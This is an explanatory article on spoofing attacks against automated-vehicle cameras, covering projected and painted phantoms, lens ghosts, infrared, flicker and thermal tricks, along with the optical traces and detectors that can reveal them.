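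The choice of detector made a bigger difference than the weather. The score was 0.71 for Faster R-CNN, a little over 0.5 for YOLOv5 and SSD, and 0.27 for RetinaNet. RetinaNet was also the worst at detecting objects in general, and Shuvo and Hossain think this is why it was harder to fool. YOLOv5's internal responses to the painted car and to an ordinary picture of a car had a correlation of about 0.97, so it had very little to distinguish them by.

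At 30 to 40 mph, a car covers the last 8 m in 0.4 to 0.6 seconds. Shuvo and Hossain compare this with the 1.5 seconds they give as the minimum for a safe reaction. The car couldn't stop in time either, since full braking from 30 mph takes about 11 m on a dry road. It would drive over the paint unharmed, but a vehicle following too closely could hit it from behind.

It is unclear whether a real car would brake. Shuvo and Hossain measured what the detectors reported, and a production car may require other evidence before it acts. In a separate traffic simulation, they assumed that a deceived car would brake and send emergency messages to other vehicles. The extra messages congested the network, and with 60 vehicles, the longest delay between safety updates rose from 170 to 287 ms.

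Geometry limits this kind of attack. Every point on a flat road appears below the horizon, so a picture on the road cannot look taller than the camera's height. To a camera mounted 1.5 m up, a van painted on the road would look unusually low.

### Phantoms without an attacker

Ordinary advertising can have the same effect as a deliberate phantom. The Ben-Gurion researchers list lottery and law-firm advertisements among the printed objects that have caused unintended behaviour in driver-assistance systems. The Tesla that stopped for a Burger King sign made the same kind of error. An ordinary billboard also stays in view for the whole approach, which gives the system much more time than a split-second phantom does.

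Such cases show that the error can happen on public roads without special equipment, but not how often. People share videos of a car braking for an advertisement, but nobody counts the billboards that cars pass without incident. The reports often omit the car's software version, so it is hard to tell whether a later update fixed the problem.

### The painted wall

In March 2025 Mark Rober, a former NASA engineer who makes science videos on YouTube, tried the opposite deception, using an image of an empty road to hide a real obstacle. He put up a polystyrene wall painted to look like the road ahead and drove a Tesla Model Y at it. The Tesla hit the wall at 40 mph, as 98.7 The River reported in *Self-Driving Tesla Crashes Into Wall Painted to Look Like a Road* (2025). A Lexus with lidar, which measures distance with laser light, stopped in time.

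Critics soon attacked the test. *Another YouTuber Attempted To Fool Tesla's FSD With A Fake Wall* (Dnistran, 2025) summarises the main complaints: Rober used basic Autopilot rather than Tesla's more advanced Full Self-Driving software, he filmed several takes, and the lidar maker Luminar supplied the Lexus. According to Hagerty's *Never Stop Driving #137*, some viewers also accused Rober of taking money from Luminar or owning its shares. Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD v13 passes the 'painted wall test' while FSD v12 fails* (2025) adds that Rober never showed which computer or software version the car had. The site also argues that any Tesla would have failed if the driver had accelerated manually and switched on Autopilot just before the wall.

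Rober responded by publishing raw footage that shows Autopilot switching off 17 frames before the impact, and he said his feet were not on the pedals (Sportskeeda, 2025). At 30 frames a second, 17 frames is just under 0.6 seconds, or about 10 m at 40 mph. A car needs roughly twice that distance to stop, so by then the crash was unavoidable. The footage does not settle the complaint that he switched Autopilot on late.

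Another YouTuber, Kyle Paul, repeated the test with Full Self-Driving switched on. His Model Y, which had a Hardware 3 computer and software version 12.5.4.2, failed to react on every attempt, and he had to brake manually. A Cybertruck with Hardware 4 and version 13 showed the wall on its screen early and stopped by itself every time.

The retest weakens the complaint about Autopilot, since the more advanced software also failed on Hardware 3. But it can't show why the Cybertruck did better, because the vehicle, cameras, computer and software were all different. Carscoops noted that Paul also didn't repeat Rober's tests with rain or a dummy child.

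Drivers are unlikely to encounter a painted road across a real one. In *Tesla Autopilot Vulnerability Exposed in Demonstration Tests* (2025), an entry in its monitor of AI incidents, the OECD classed the demonstration crash as a hazard rather than an incident because nobody was hurt.

The Cybertruck passed the wall test but might still brake for a projected pedestrian. The Model Y failed that test by not braking when it should have, and braking for a phantom is the opposite error. Software that brakes more readily for anything odd in its path could pass the wall test but become easier to stop with a projection.

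None of these teams tested a Tesla with Hardware 4 using a projected or on-screen phantom. The Tesla phantom results come from a 2020 study of a car with radar, while Tesla's newer cars rely on cameras for driver assistance. The results are therefore poor evidence of how a Tesla sold in 2026 would react, and it could be more or less vulnerable.

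## Can false objects be created by light sent straight into the camera?

An attacker can also aim light at the lens so that a false image forms inside the camera. The phantoms described so far appeared on a surface such as asphalt, a screen or paper, where a passenger could see them and a second camera would record them in the same place. This image isn't on any surface in the street, so a passenger sees a bright light at most, and a check for projected signs can't rely on brick or asphalt showing through.

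A projector pointed at a camera appears in the image as a bright patch at its own position, because the lens focuses light from one direction onto one spot on the sensor. A false sign can appear elsewhere in the image only if some of the light takes a different path through the lens.

### Ghosts in the lens

A camera lens usually contains several glass elements. Most light passes through them, but each surface reflects a little, and some of this reflected light bounces between the elements before it reaches the sensor. When the sun or a strong lamp shines into the lens, the stray light forms pale shapes called ghosts. They take their outline from the lens opening, so a six-sided opening produces hexagons.

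A lamp of a single colour produces plain ghosts. A projector sends out many beams of different colours, and Man, Li and Gerdes (2020), in *GhostImage*, found that several of these beams can land in the same ghost and form a picture there. Automatic exposure helps the picture stand out. When the projector's light enters the lens, the camera reduces its exposure and the real scene gets darker. The researchers model the share of its brightness that the scene keeps as

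E / (E + P)

where E is the surrounding light at the camera and P is the light from the projector. With their indoor example values of 300 and 400 lux, the scene keeps about 43% of its brightness.

The team tested a camera designed for automated driving, together with a classifier trained on eight kinds of traffic sign. In some tests the ghost appeared against a blackboard, to create a sign where there was none. In others it covered a printed sign, to change how the classifier labelled it. An attempt succeeded only if the classifier gave the label that the attacker wanted:

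| Distance | Creating a sign | Changing a printed sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 41% | 33% |
| 2 m | 36% | 33% |
| 3 m | 34% | 34% |
| 4 m | 15% | 10% |
| 5 m | 10% | 0% |

A random choice among eight signs would be right 12.5% of the time, so the attack did no better than chance at 5 m and barely better at 4 m. The main reason is that the ghost's resolution fell from 32 by 32 projector pixels at 1 m to 2 by 2 at 5 m. (The team's own formula gives about 6 by 6 at 5 m, so the results for longer distances may be too low.) The optics also distorted the picture. When the researchers added the same images in software instead of projecting them, 98% of attempts to create a sign succeeded at 1 m.

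Success rates rose as high as 100% when the attacker knew how the classifier worked and optimised the pattern against it. These patterns were adversarial, although the more detailed ones still looked somewhat like signs. They worked less well on a second camera with a simpler lens, creating the intended sign in 75% of attempts at 1 m and 12.5% at 4 m. The team had not adjusted its optical model to that camera.

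Outdoors, the researchers put the first camera on a car's bonnet near a stop sign, about 4 m from the projector. Optimised patterns changed the label in 51% of attempts at dusk and 42.9% at night, but never at noon, when sunlight reached 40,000 lux. A stronger projector could work in brighter daylight.

All these percentages come from a classifier that received the part of the image containing the ghost. In a car, an object detector would first have to mark that area. Man and colleagues show one injected stop sign that the detector YOLOv3 recognised, but they give no detection rate. The attacker would also have to keep the ghost in place while the car moved.

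### Telling a ghost from an object

The position of a ghost depends on the position of its light source. When Man and colleagues moved a flashlight in front of the camera, each ghost stayed on the straight line through the flashlight and the centre of the image. If the light is x pixels to the right of the centre and y pixels above it, the ghost is at

(−x / r, −y / r)

where r is a constant for that ghost. Suppose r is 2 and the light is 400 pixels to the right of the centre and 200 above it. The ghost is then 200 pixels to the left and 100 below.

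Suppose the car turns slightly to the right, which moves the light 100 pixels to the left in the image. A distant road sign also moves about 100 pixels to the left, but the ghost moves 50 pixels to the right. Some ghosts have a negative r and appear on the same side as the light, but they usually still move by a different amount from the scene.

These checks follow from the optics, but the 2020 study did not test them as a spoof detector. The light can be outside the image, which leaves a program no visible source from which to draw the line. Several ghosts from the same light would still lie on one line, which might be enough to identify them. A street at night contains many lamps, and some of the lines drawn from them will pass through real signs.

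Man and colleagues add that ghosts are often transparent and hard to find, and that an attacker could design one to evade a ghost detector. They also worry that harmless ghosts would cause false alarms. Those false alarms matter for a program that looks for attackers, but a program that only has to decide whether a road sign is real can reject harmless ghosts too.

Two other traces are weaker signs of an attack. The injected patterns had a blue tint because the projector and camera together preserved blue better than red or green, but another combination might produce a different tint. The scene also darkens when the projector comes on, but it may also darken when a car with bright headlights approaches. The 2020 study did not test either trace as an indicator. A later paper on the same attack, *Remote Perception Attacks against Camera-based Object Recognition Systems and Countermeasures*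 (2023), also covers defences.

The rule about the line applies only to ghosts formed in the lens. Man and colleagues also laid a pattern over the scene by reflecting it off a sheet of glass in front of the camera, much as the *Ghost Attack* study did with faces. Such a reflection can appear away from the line.

### Infrared light

People can see light with wavelengths up to about 760 nanometres. According to *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026), a study of infrared attacks on traffic sign recognition, typical sensors in vehicle cameras also respond to near-infrared light, from 780 to 1,000 nanometres. A pattern of this light can therefore appear in the camera's image while the driver sees an ordinary sign. Infrared has no visible colour, so the camera records it as red, purple or magenta, depending on the sensor.

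*Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) used infrared patterns to make models misread real traffic signs, in some cases as a sign the attacker had chosen. People couldn't see the patterns. The light reflected off the sign into the camera, so the pattern was on a surface, unlike a lens ghost. The attack did not create false signs, and the team tested it only on openly available models, not on any manufacturer's system.

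The team also built a spoof detector that divides the image into regions. They report an F1 score of up to 99%. An F1 score combines the share of attacks that a detector flags with the share of its alarms that are correct, and is high only when both are. The score does not measure how well colour alone would work. A magenta patch stands out less on a red sign than on a white one, and a sunset or a brake light can also turn a sign red.

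A filter that blocks infrared would remove the pattern, and Man and colleagues left infrared out of their study because such filters are easy to add. But a camera that films with infrared lamps at night can't use the filter then. A vehicle could instead compare images from two cameras, one with a filter and one without, because the pattern would appear only in the unfiltered image. This comparison also follows from the optics and is not the method that scored 99%.

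### Flickering light and the rolling shutter

Many cameras have a rolling shutter, so the sensor records an image one row after another, usually from top to bottom. A global shutter records all the rows at once. As *Invisible Perturbations* (2020) explains, if the light changes while a rolling-shutter camera is recording an image, some rows receive more light than others and the image has horizontal stripes. Pulses of coloured light produce coloured stripes. If the pulses are fast enough, the light looks steady to people.

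Suppose that each row starts 0.02 milliseconds after the one above it and collects light for 1 millisecond. A flash lasting 2 milliseconds then affects

(2 + 1) / 0.02 = 150 rows

and the outermost of these only faintly. In the dark, a camera may collect light for 20 milliseconds per row. The same flash would then affect 1,100 rows, so an image with 1,000 rows might become brighter all over without showing a clear stripe. Sharp stripes need short exposures, which cameras mostly use in bright conditions, when the flash has to compete with daylight.

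A flickering lamp that lights the whole view changes each image row across its full width, so it can produce bands but not the outline of a pedestrian. It is therefore better suited to hiding or relabelling objects than to creating them. In *They See Me Rollin'*, Baker and colleagues (2021) shone a bright, rapidly changing light at seven cameras and hid up to 75% of the objects that detectors would otherwise have found. In *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), stripes caused a classifier to misread traffic signs but barely affected the detector that located them. A spoof detector could therefore still examine the area that the object detector had marked.

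Baker and colleagues found that common measures of image distortion did not reveal their attack. They then added a component to the object detector's network and trained it to recognise the attack, which they report it did accurately.

The way the sensor works suggests two simpler checks. The stripes caused by flashing light always follow the sensor's rows, so they stay parallel to the edge of the image when the camera tilts, whereas stripes painted on a sign appear tilted along with the sign. The flashing light's stripes also drift from one frame to the next unless the flashes are synchronized with the camera. None of these studies reports testing either check on its own. Ordinary LED lamps and displays can flicker too, so stripes are not proof of an attack.

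### False pedestrians in thermal images

Thermal cameras record the heat objects give off, at wavelengths of about 8 to 14 micrometres, far longer than near-infrared. Some automated vehicles use them to find people at night or in fog. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (2026), a survey of thermal attacks, notes that vehicle software often gives thermal detections more weight when ordinary cameras lose contrast. A false pedestrian in the thermal image would therefore have the most influence when the ordinary camera is least able to show that nobody is there.

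In *The Heat is On*, Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested three thermal cameras with an inexpensive heat lamp. The lamp could hide real pedestrians because the cameras adjusted the image to such a hot object, leaving too little contrast to show a person clearly. The team also found two ways to create false pedestrians, one through the camera's calibration and one through its lens.

A thermal camera's pixel readings drift with temperature, so its software repeatedly estimates and corrects each pixel's error. If a hot, person-shaped object stays in view, the software treats some of its heat as drift. The correction remains after the object is gone, leaving a person-shaped patch in the image that appears too cold. The patch lasts until the next calibration, which usually comes after 2 to 5 minutes.

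After exposing the cameras to the lamp, the researchers drove them 500 m at 40 km/h. The patch produced false pedestrian detections at least 91.8% of the time with one camera, 83.6% with another and 55.1% with the third. Results were similar at 10 km/h, as expected for an error that travels with the camera. During the exposure, the lamp had to be within 50 cm of two of the cameras and 3 m of the third. The researchers did not measure whether a vehicle would brake.

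The object detectors classified the patch as a person, although the two should be easy to distinguish when the car is moving. A real pedestrian grows in the image as the car approaches, while the patch stays the same size and in the same position. The patch is also colder than its surroundings, whereas people are usually warmer than theirs except in hot weather.

Bhupathiraju and colleagues tested neither difference as an indicator. Instead, they changed the calibration to stop updating any pixel whose correction keeps rising for too long. This suppressed the patch in a recorded sequence. When a real pedestrian stood in front of the camera for 5 minutes, the updates paused for only 3.6 seconds, and an object detector still recognised the person with 92% confidence.

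The second kind of false pedestrian is a lens ghost. Thermal cameras have round lens openings and special lens materials that preserve the shape of the heat source, so a person-shaped source produces a person-shaped ghost. In night tests with a stationary camera 1 to 2 m from the lamp, the three object detectors classified the ghost as a pedestrian in 61% to 100% of images. When the camera moved towards the lamp at 2.5 km/h, the rate was 76% for Faster R-CNN and below 30% for the other two.

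Adding an ordinary camera did not prevent false detections. The researchers took pairs of thermal and ordinary images, inserted ghosts into the thermal ones, and gave the pairs to two models that combine both types of image. The models detected false pedestrians in up to 98% and 91% of cases, although the ordinary images showed nothing there.

The team tested a defence based on the position of thermal ghosts, which appear directly opposite the heat source, at the same distance from the image centre. A program looks for areas much hotter than a human body and darkens the pixels opposite them. This suppressed every ghost in the tests. It could also darken a real pedestrian opposite a hot exhaust pipe, but the team reports no test of that case.

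## What traces do a screen or a projector leave in the image?

Nassi and colleagues looked for indicators by comparing hundreds of phantoms, in various surroundings, with images of real objects. They listed seven aspects in which the two can differ, and added that the list may be incomplete:

| Aspect | What can give a phantom away |
|---|---|
| Size | It is too large or small for its distance |
| Viewing angle | It faces a direction that doesn't fit the camera's position |
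| Focus | It is sharper or more blurred than its surroundings |
| Context | It is somewhere such an object doesn't belong |
| Surface | Brick, leaves or other texture shows through it |
| Lighting | It is too bright, or lit differently from its surroundings |
| Depth | It is flat where the real object would be solid |

A program can check surface and lighting from the object's pixels alone, and GhostBusters has one model for each. Blur also shows at the object's edges. Checking the other aspects mostly requires comparing the object with the rest of the scene or with other frames.

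The phantoms in the GhostBusters data were projections. Screens leave different traces, such as a pixel grid and flicker. Much of the evidence about these traces comes from research on recapture, which means photographing an image that is displayed on a screen, printed or projected. That research is mainly meant to help stop fraud and leaks, and the cameras are usually less than a metre from the screen.

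### A projector can only add light

A projector shines on a surface that other light already reaches. The surface reflects the same share of both, so a bright part of the projected picture exceeds an unlit part beside it by a factor of

(A + P) / A

where A is the ambient light and P is the light from the projector. With 100 lux from the projector and 10 lux from a street lamp, the contrast is 11 to 1. In daylight of 10,000 lux, it is 1.01 to 1. That is about one step on a camera's usual scale of 256 brightness levels, which image noise easily hides. This explains why projected signs fooled the Mobileye unit most often in the evening and at night.

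A painted sign keeps its contrast in any light. If the white paint reflects 80% of the light and the black paint 4%, the contrast is 20 to 1 at noon and at dusk. A pale sign in bright surroundings is therefore suspicious, though fog, glare and faded paint can make a real sign look pale too.

No part of a projected image can be darker than the surface without the projector's light. If a speed limit sign is projected onto a wall, its black digits are bare wall, so they match the wall outside the sign in brightness and texture. On a pale wall they look grey. This clue is much weaker on a dark surface such as asphalt, which already looks nearly black. Most projectors also leak a little light into black areas, which on a dark night can leave a faint rectangle around the picture.

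Ambient light also makes projected colours paler. If a grey wall receives 10 units each of red, green and blue ambient light and a projector adds 100 units of red, the wall reflects 11 times as much red as green. With 100 units of each colour in the ambient light, the ratio falls to 2 and the red turns pink. The Mobileye unit accepted even a black-and-white sign, so pale colours may not stop an object detector from accepting a projection, but a separate check could use them to help detect it.

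At night, a projected sign tends to give off more light than a real one, according to Nassi and colleagues. An attacker could dim the projector, but this would also reduce the contrast. They add that a car's headlights can wash out a projection in front of it. Light from a small source weakens with the square of the distance, so headlights that add 10 lux to the wall at 30 m add about 40 lux at 15 m. With the street lamp and projector above, the contrast drops from 6:1 at 30 m to 3:1 at 15 m. A real sign keeps its contrast and gets brighter, because most road signs have a coating that reflects headlight beams back towards the car. This difference disappears if the headlights miss the wall.

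### Brick and leaves show through

A point on the surface has a brightness proportional to

R × (A + P)

where R is the share of light that the point reflects. If mortar reflects 50% of the light and brick 25%, the mortar lines in an evenly lit part of the picture are twice as bright as the bricks. A stronger projector raises both by the same factor, so it cannot hide the pattern.

Leaves distort a projected picture even more. They reflect little red light, so a red sign projected onto a hedge looks dark and patchy, and the uneven surface breaks up its outline. Nassi and colleagues argue that this limits attackers to smooth surfaces. A plain white wall or the side of a van would show almost no texture.

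Distance also hides texture. In an image from a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, rows of bricks that repeat every 75 mm are just under 4 pixels apart at 20 m and less than 2 pixels apart at 40 m, which is too close for the camera to record them properly. Real signs can also have misleading textures, such as dirt, stickers or the shadows of leaves.

### How a pixel grid turns into bands

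A screen has a regular grid of pixels, and the camera's sensor has its own grid. When two fine patterns overlap, they can produce a much coarser pattern called moiré, as two layers of net curtain do.

In *mID*, Cheng, Ji and colleagues (2021) explain moiré as the product of two waves. Multiplying waves with frequencies f1 and f2 produces two new waves, at f1 + f2 and f1 − f2. The wave at f1 − f2 can be coarse enough to appear as ripples, while the other is too fine to notice.

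Take a tablet with 264 pixels per inch, which are 96 µm apart. A camera 400 mm away has a lens with a focal length of 6 mm, so the image of the grid on the sensor is 6/400 of its real size, and its pixels are 1.44 µm apart. The camera's own pixels are 1.2 µm apart, so the display's grid has a frequency of

1.2 / 1.44 = 0.83 cycles per camera pixel

A sensor needs at least two pixels per cycle to record a pattern correctly, so any frequency above 0.5 cycles per pixel appears as a false, coarser pattern, an effect called aliasing. The sensor's grid has a frequency of 1 cycle per pixel. If the screen's pixel grid, as projected onto the sensor, differs from that by 0.17 cycles per pixel, the false pattern has bands about 6 pixels wide, counting one light and one dark stripe as a band.

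Small changes in distance have a large effect:

| Distance | Grid cycles per camera pixel | Pattern in the image |
|---|---|---|
| 200 mm | 0.42 | The grid itself, repeating every 2.4 pixels |
| 300 mm | 0.62 | Bands 2.7 pixels wide |
| 400 mm | 0.83 | Bands 6 pixels wide |
| 450 mm | 0.94 | Bands 15 pixels wide |
| 480 mm | 1.00 | Bands over 400 pixels wide |

At 480 mm the two grids match almost exactly, and the bands are so wide that they could be mistaken for uneven lighting. Turning the screen rotates the bands, and tilting it makes their width vary across the picture. The red, green and blue parts of each display pixel usually sit side by side, so the bands of the three colours are offset from each other, which produces coloured fringes.

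Moiré is regular enough to carry information. To help companies trace leaks, Cheng and colleagues slightly altered what a screen displayed so that the moiré in any photograph of it would contain an identity number. In tests with five displays and six smartphones, they recovered the right number 96% of the time on average. They designed the display pattern for this purpose, so the result doesn't show that ordinary moiré is as easy to detect.

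### Why a distant billboard shows no grid

An outdoor billboard might have LEDs 10 mm apart. At 50 m, those LEDs are 0.2 pixels apart in the image from a car camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. Each pixel then collects light from a patch five LEDs wide, which averages out most of the LED pattern.

A lens blurs out any repeating pattern finer than about the wavelength of the light multiplied by the lens's f-number. For green light and an f/1.8 lens, this limit is 0.55 × 1.8, or about 1 µm, which is a third of a pixel if the camera's pixels are 3 µm wide. The image of the LED grid becomes this fine at 30 m, so the grid leaves no moiré at greater distances. The trace gets stronger as the car approaches, and within 5 m the sensor can record the grid directly. But a car travelling at 50 km/h covers the last 30 m in just over 2 seconds, so it may have to decide whether to brake while the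 trace is still faint.

A billboard with LEDs 6 mm apart would not produce moiré until the car was within 18 m. Moiré is therefore a much more useful sign of spoofing in face recognition, where an attacker holds a screen close to the camera, than in traffic.

At any distance, the camera's focus affects whether moiré appears. *Moiré Zero* (2025) describes how display manufacturers photograph their panels to look for dead pixels and defocus the camera to suppress moiré, which also blurs the defects. A slightly out-of-focus camera could likewise miss the moiré from a spoof.

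### Flicker from the screen

Many screens adjust their brightness by switching on and off very quickly. The longer they stay on in each cycle, the brighter they look. Like a flickering lamp, such a screen produces light and dark bands in a rolling-shutter camera's image.

In *SCREENID*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured this flicker in 50 phone screens and collected published figures for 300 more, covering phones from 2016 to 2019. About 68% flickered fewer than 2,000 times a second, and 97% fewer than 10,000 times. A camera that records 1,080 rows 30 times a second reads at least 32,400 rows a second, which is fast enough to capture the flicker of nearly all these screens. At that rate, a screen that flickers 240 times a second would produce a band every 135 rows.

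These bands also require a short exposure. With an exposure of 4.2 milliseconds, each row collects light for one full cycle of a 240 Hz screen, so every row receives the same amount of light and the bands disappear.

A lamp's bands follow the sensor's rows, but those from an OLED screen can run at an angle to them. Each OLED pixel produces its own light, and the rows of pixels flicker slightly out of step with one another. Li and colleagues show that this makes the bands change in width and angle as the screen moves or turns. The bands also stop at the edge of the screen, whereas a flickering street lamp affects everything it lights.

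Some screens dim by lowering the voltage instead, so they don't flicker in this way. Many genuine traffic lights and electronic speed limit signs do flicker, so bands on a speed limit sign may show only that the sign is electronic. Projectors can leave a related trace, because many show red, green and blue in turn, and a short exposure can catch more of one colour than the others.

### Colours, compression and edges

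A screen makes every colour by mixing three, so it cannot reproduce some of the most vivid colours in nature. It also has a maximum brightness, and few displays can match the range of a real scene, where sunlight glinting off a car can be thousands of times brighter than the shadow beneath it. A recaptured photograph has also gone through two cameras' colour and contrast adjustments, which can shift colours and remove detail from the darkest and brightest parts. These traces are of limited help with road signs, because screens can reproduce the plain red, white and black of most signs fairly well.

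Compression leaves traces in files. JPEG, the most common format for photographs, divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and rounds the numbers that describe each block. If the first program to save the file rounds them to multiples of 6 and a second program rounds to multiples of 4, the values 0, 6, 12, 18 and 24 become 0, 8, 12, 20 and 24. The values 4 and 16 never occur, which shows that someone saved the file twice.

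Recapture destroys most traces of an image's earlier compression. The second camera captures the picture at a new size and angle, so the old and new compression blocks no longer line up, and its noise fills the gaps that the first compression left in the image data. *Mitigating S-RAHA* (Sood, Natgunanathan and colleagues, 2026) lists compression analysis among the checks that recapture defeats. If the original was heavily compressed, its blocks may still be visible on the screen. Otherwise, double compression is better evidence of an edited file than of a spoof shown to a live camera.

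Recapturing an image from a screen or projection softens its edges, because the first camera blurs them slightly and the second blurs them again. If each camera adds a blur 1 pixel wide, the combined blur is about 1.4 pixels wide, because the squares of the widths add when the blurs are independent. Motion and poor focus also soften edges, so a soft edge is stronger evidence of recapture when other objects at the same distance look sharp.

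### How well recapture detectors work

According to *Domain Generalization for Document Authentication against Practical Recapturing Attacks* (2021), research on recaptured photographs of natural scenes began as early as 2010 and showed that people cannot easily tell photographs of images on an LCD screen from the originals by eye.

An early method by Thongkamwitoon and colleagues measured how gradually brightness changes across sharp edges. Sood and colleagues report that it detected more than 99% of recaptured images using only two features. The tests covered only LCD screens under controlled conditions.

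Sood and colleagues built a newer detector to stop people from photographing a private picture on someone's phone and passing it on. A neural network checks each image before a messaging app sends it. Its first layer starts with standard edge filters, which respond to sudden changes in brightness. The team collected 1,500 original photographs and 1,500 recaptures from LCD and OLED screens, and set aside 450 of these images for the test:

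| Type of image | Number tested | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recaptured | 225 | 2 missed | 0.89% |
| Original | 225 | 4 flagged | 1.78% |

An ordinary network without the edge filters classified 94.2% of the images correctly, compared with a reported 98.9% for the new one. (The reported figure implies five errors, but the two error rates add up to six.)

The true error rates could be noticeably higher. With 2 misses in 225 images, the 95% confidence interval extends to about 3%. During training, the network's accuracy on a separate set of 450 images levelled off at 94 to 95%. The 4-point gap between the two sets is unlikely to be chance given their sizes, so the test set may have been easier.

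Both misses involved high-end OLED screens photographed almost head-on, in light that matched the screen's brightness. The team took its photographs at angles of 15 to 45 degrees. If these angles are measured from head-on, the test included few of the views that caused the misses. An attacker would probably hold a phone straight in front of a face recognition camera.

It is also unclear which traces the network used. The researchers credit moiré, grid patterns and softened edges, but their software first shrinks every image to 224 by 224 pixels. A typical phone photograph is about 4,000 pixels wide, so the 6-pixel bands in the tablet example would shrink to a third of a pixel. Only bands wider than about 36 pixels would still be recorded accurately, although crude shrinking can turn fine bands into new, coarser ones. A softened edge would look sharp again. The network may have relied more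 on colour, lighting or wide bands than the researchers suggest.

Blurring the recaptured images and changing their contrast reduced accuracy by only 2 to 3%. The researchers caution that the detector still needs testing on printed photographs and larger cameras. It classifies whole photographs taken 20 to 50 cm from a screen, which is much easier than classifying a small sign on a distant billboard.

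### False alarms

Some features of original photographs resemble traces of recapture and can cause false alarms. The four originals that the detector flagged mostly had extreme motion blur, reflections from glass or heavy compression. Sood and colleagues also mention flickering lights and blurred backgrounds in close-up photographs.

Clothing can produce moiré without a screen. Tight weaves, fine stripes and herringbone patterns interact with the sensor's grid just as a display does. *Fabric Image Demoiréing Benchmark from Synthesis to Restoration* (Wei and Guo, 2026) describes how the two kinds differ. A display's grid is strictly regular, so its moiré has a few distinct frequencies and usually covers the whole screen. Fabric is less regular, and it folds and stretches, so its moiré has a broad mix of frequencies and stays within the garment.

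A spoof detector could use these differences, but Wei and Guo studied how to remove fabric moiré, not how to tell it from a spoof. The risk of confusing the two is greatest in face recognition, where a shirt may be in view at close range. A car camera cannot resolve the weave of a pedestrian's coat at 20 m, but shirt stripes that repeat every 10 mm would produce moiré at about the same distances as the billboard above.

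### Software that removes moiré

Software for removing moiré from photographs of screens is improving. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) note in *UniDemoiré* that earlier programs tended to work well only on the kind of moiré in their training data. They recorded 150,000 moiré patterns on blank white screens, using six phones and six displays, and created more with an image generator. Blending these patterns with ordinary photographs gave them a much more varied training set.

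Removing moiré does not have to blur the picture. The network in *Moiré Zero*, trained on images from display inspections, removed the bands but kept tiny defects visible. A soft image is therefore not a reliable sign that someone has removed moiré.

Software that removes moiré helps an attacker who sends a file, such as a recaptured photograph uploaded to an app. It is much less useful for spoofing a live camera, because the moiré forms inside the defender's camera, where the attacker cannot edit it. But the defender could accidentally remove the evidence if the camera filters out moiré to improve its pictures. A spoof detector that uses such a camera needs access to the image before this step.

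Removing moiré with software can make deepfake detectors perform worse. *Through the Lens* (Tariq, Heo and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 detectors on real and fake videos of people, filmed from four monitors. Filming from a screen lowered the detectors' scores by an average of 10.1 percentage points. After software removed most of the visible moiré, the average loss grew to 14.7 points, because the software also erased fine details that the detectors relied on. A recapture detector that relies on fine details could have the same problem, although the study did not test one.

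### Better screens leave fewer traces

In that study, Tariq and colleagues saw the strongest moiré on two monitors with relatively few pixels per inch. The deepfake detectors' scores fell by 11.6 and 11.4 points with these monitors, and by 8.0 points with a 4K monitor. The score drops do not measure the strength of the moiré, but both findings suggest that screens with more pixels per inch are harder to spot. The team did not test OLED screens, which they expect to produce weaker moiré.

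If the tablet's display had 460 pixels per inch instead of 264, the image of its grid at 400 mm would repeat every 0.83 µm. That is too fine for an f/1.8 lens to form, so the moiré would disappear. At 230 mm, the grid would be as coarse on the sensor as the original display's grid at 400 mm. A system that makes users hold their faces close to the camera could therefore keep this indicator useful for longer as displays become denser.

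A printed picture has no display pixels. *Breaking Infrared Recapture Detection* (2026) reports an attack in which printed images got past both detectors that use only the image and detectors that measure depth.

### Moiré as proof that a scene is real

Moiré can also help to show that a video is genuine. *Moiré Video Authentication* (Qing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) proposes that speakers at events such as press conferences wear a badge that produces moiré. The badge has a sheet of tiny ridged lenses, 0.508 mm apart, over printed lines 0.52 mm apart. Together they form bands about 22 mm wide.

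A small gap separates the two layers, so when the badge or camera moves sideways, the layers shift slightly against each other and the bands move. In a real video, the bands move in step with the badge's movement across the image, after a correction for any camera rotation. Software measures both movements and calculates their correlation, which is close to 1 if they match. This calculation does not require the distance to the badge.

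The team recorded 87 real videos and used three AI video generators to imitate them, giving each generator a real first frame. The average correlation was 0.87 for real videos and 0.57 for generated ones. This was a difficult test for the method because the researchers kept only the 92 most convincing of 321 generated videos and corrected the badge tracking by hand. The correlations for the two groups overlapped. If they followed normal distributions with the reported spreads, a threshold of 0.75 would reject about 20% of the real videos and accept about 20% of the generated ones.

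The method needs movement between the badge and the camera, and it cannot detect a face swap that leaves the badge untouched. Qing and colleagues designed it to detect generated video, not spoofing. If someone replayed a genuine recording of the badge on a screen in front of a fixed camera, it would probably pass, since the bands and the badge would still move together. If that camera moved, the badge would shift in the image without a matching change in its bands, and the correlation should fall.

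The badge would not work on road signs at its present size. The team tested it at 1 to 3 m, and a car camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels could not resolve 22 mm bands beyond about 11 m.

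## Can depth, motion or focus show that an object is only a flat image?

A better screen or a smoother wall can remove the traces of a display, but the picture still lies on a surface at a definite distance. A program can measure that distance by comparing the views of two cameras, successive views from one moving camera, or images from one lens at different focus settings. It can also infer the distance from a single image with a trained model, which is called monocular depth estimation. Unlike the measurements, which depend on where the light comes from, the model's estimate depends on what the image looks like, so a convincing spoof can mislead it.

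### How fast a figure grows

In the earlier example, the pedestrian at 30 m and the 0.6 m picture at 10 m both appear 60 pixels tall. After the car drives 5 m towards them, the pedestrian is 25 m away and appears 72 pixels tall, an increase of 20%. The picture is 5 m away and appears 120 pixels tall, an increase of 100%. The 5.4 m figure on a building 90 m away grows by only 6%.

If a stationary figure grows by a factor s while the camera advances by a distance d, the figure was originally at a distance of

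Z = d × s / (s − 1)

If a figure's image grows by a factor of 1.2 while the car drives 5 m, the figure was 30 m away at the start, and a factor of 2 means it was 10 m away. The car calculates how far it has driven from its speed, and can then use the distance to the figure to calculate the figure's true height. The method tolerates small errors. If the second measurement of the real pedestrian is wrong by a pixel, the calculated distance is still between 28 and 32 m.

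This test can detect a figure of the wrong size, but it can't show that the figure is flat, because a life-size poster at 30 m also grows by 20%. Nor can a program reject every figure that fails to match an adult, because a child 1.2 m tall at 20 m also appears 60 pixels tall and grows by 33%. It could more safely reject a standing figure only 0.6 m tall, which is shorter than almost any child who can walk.

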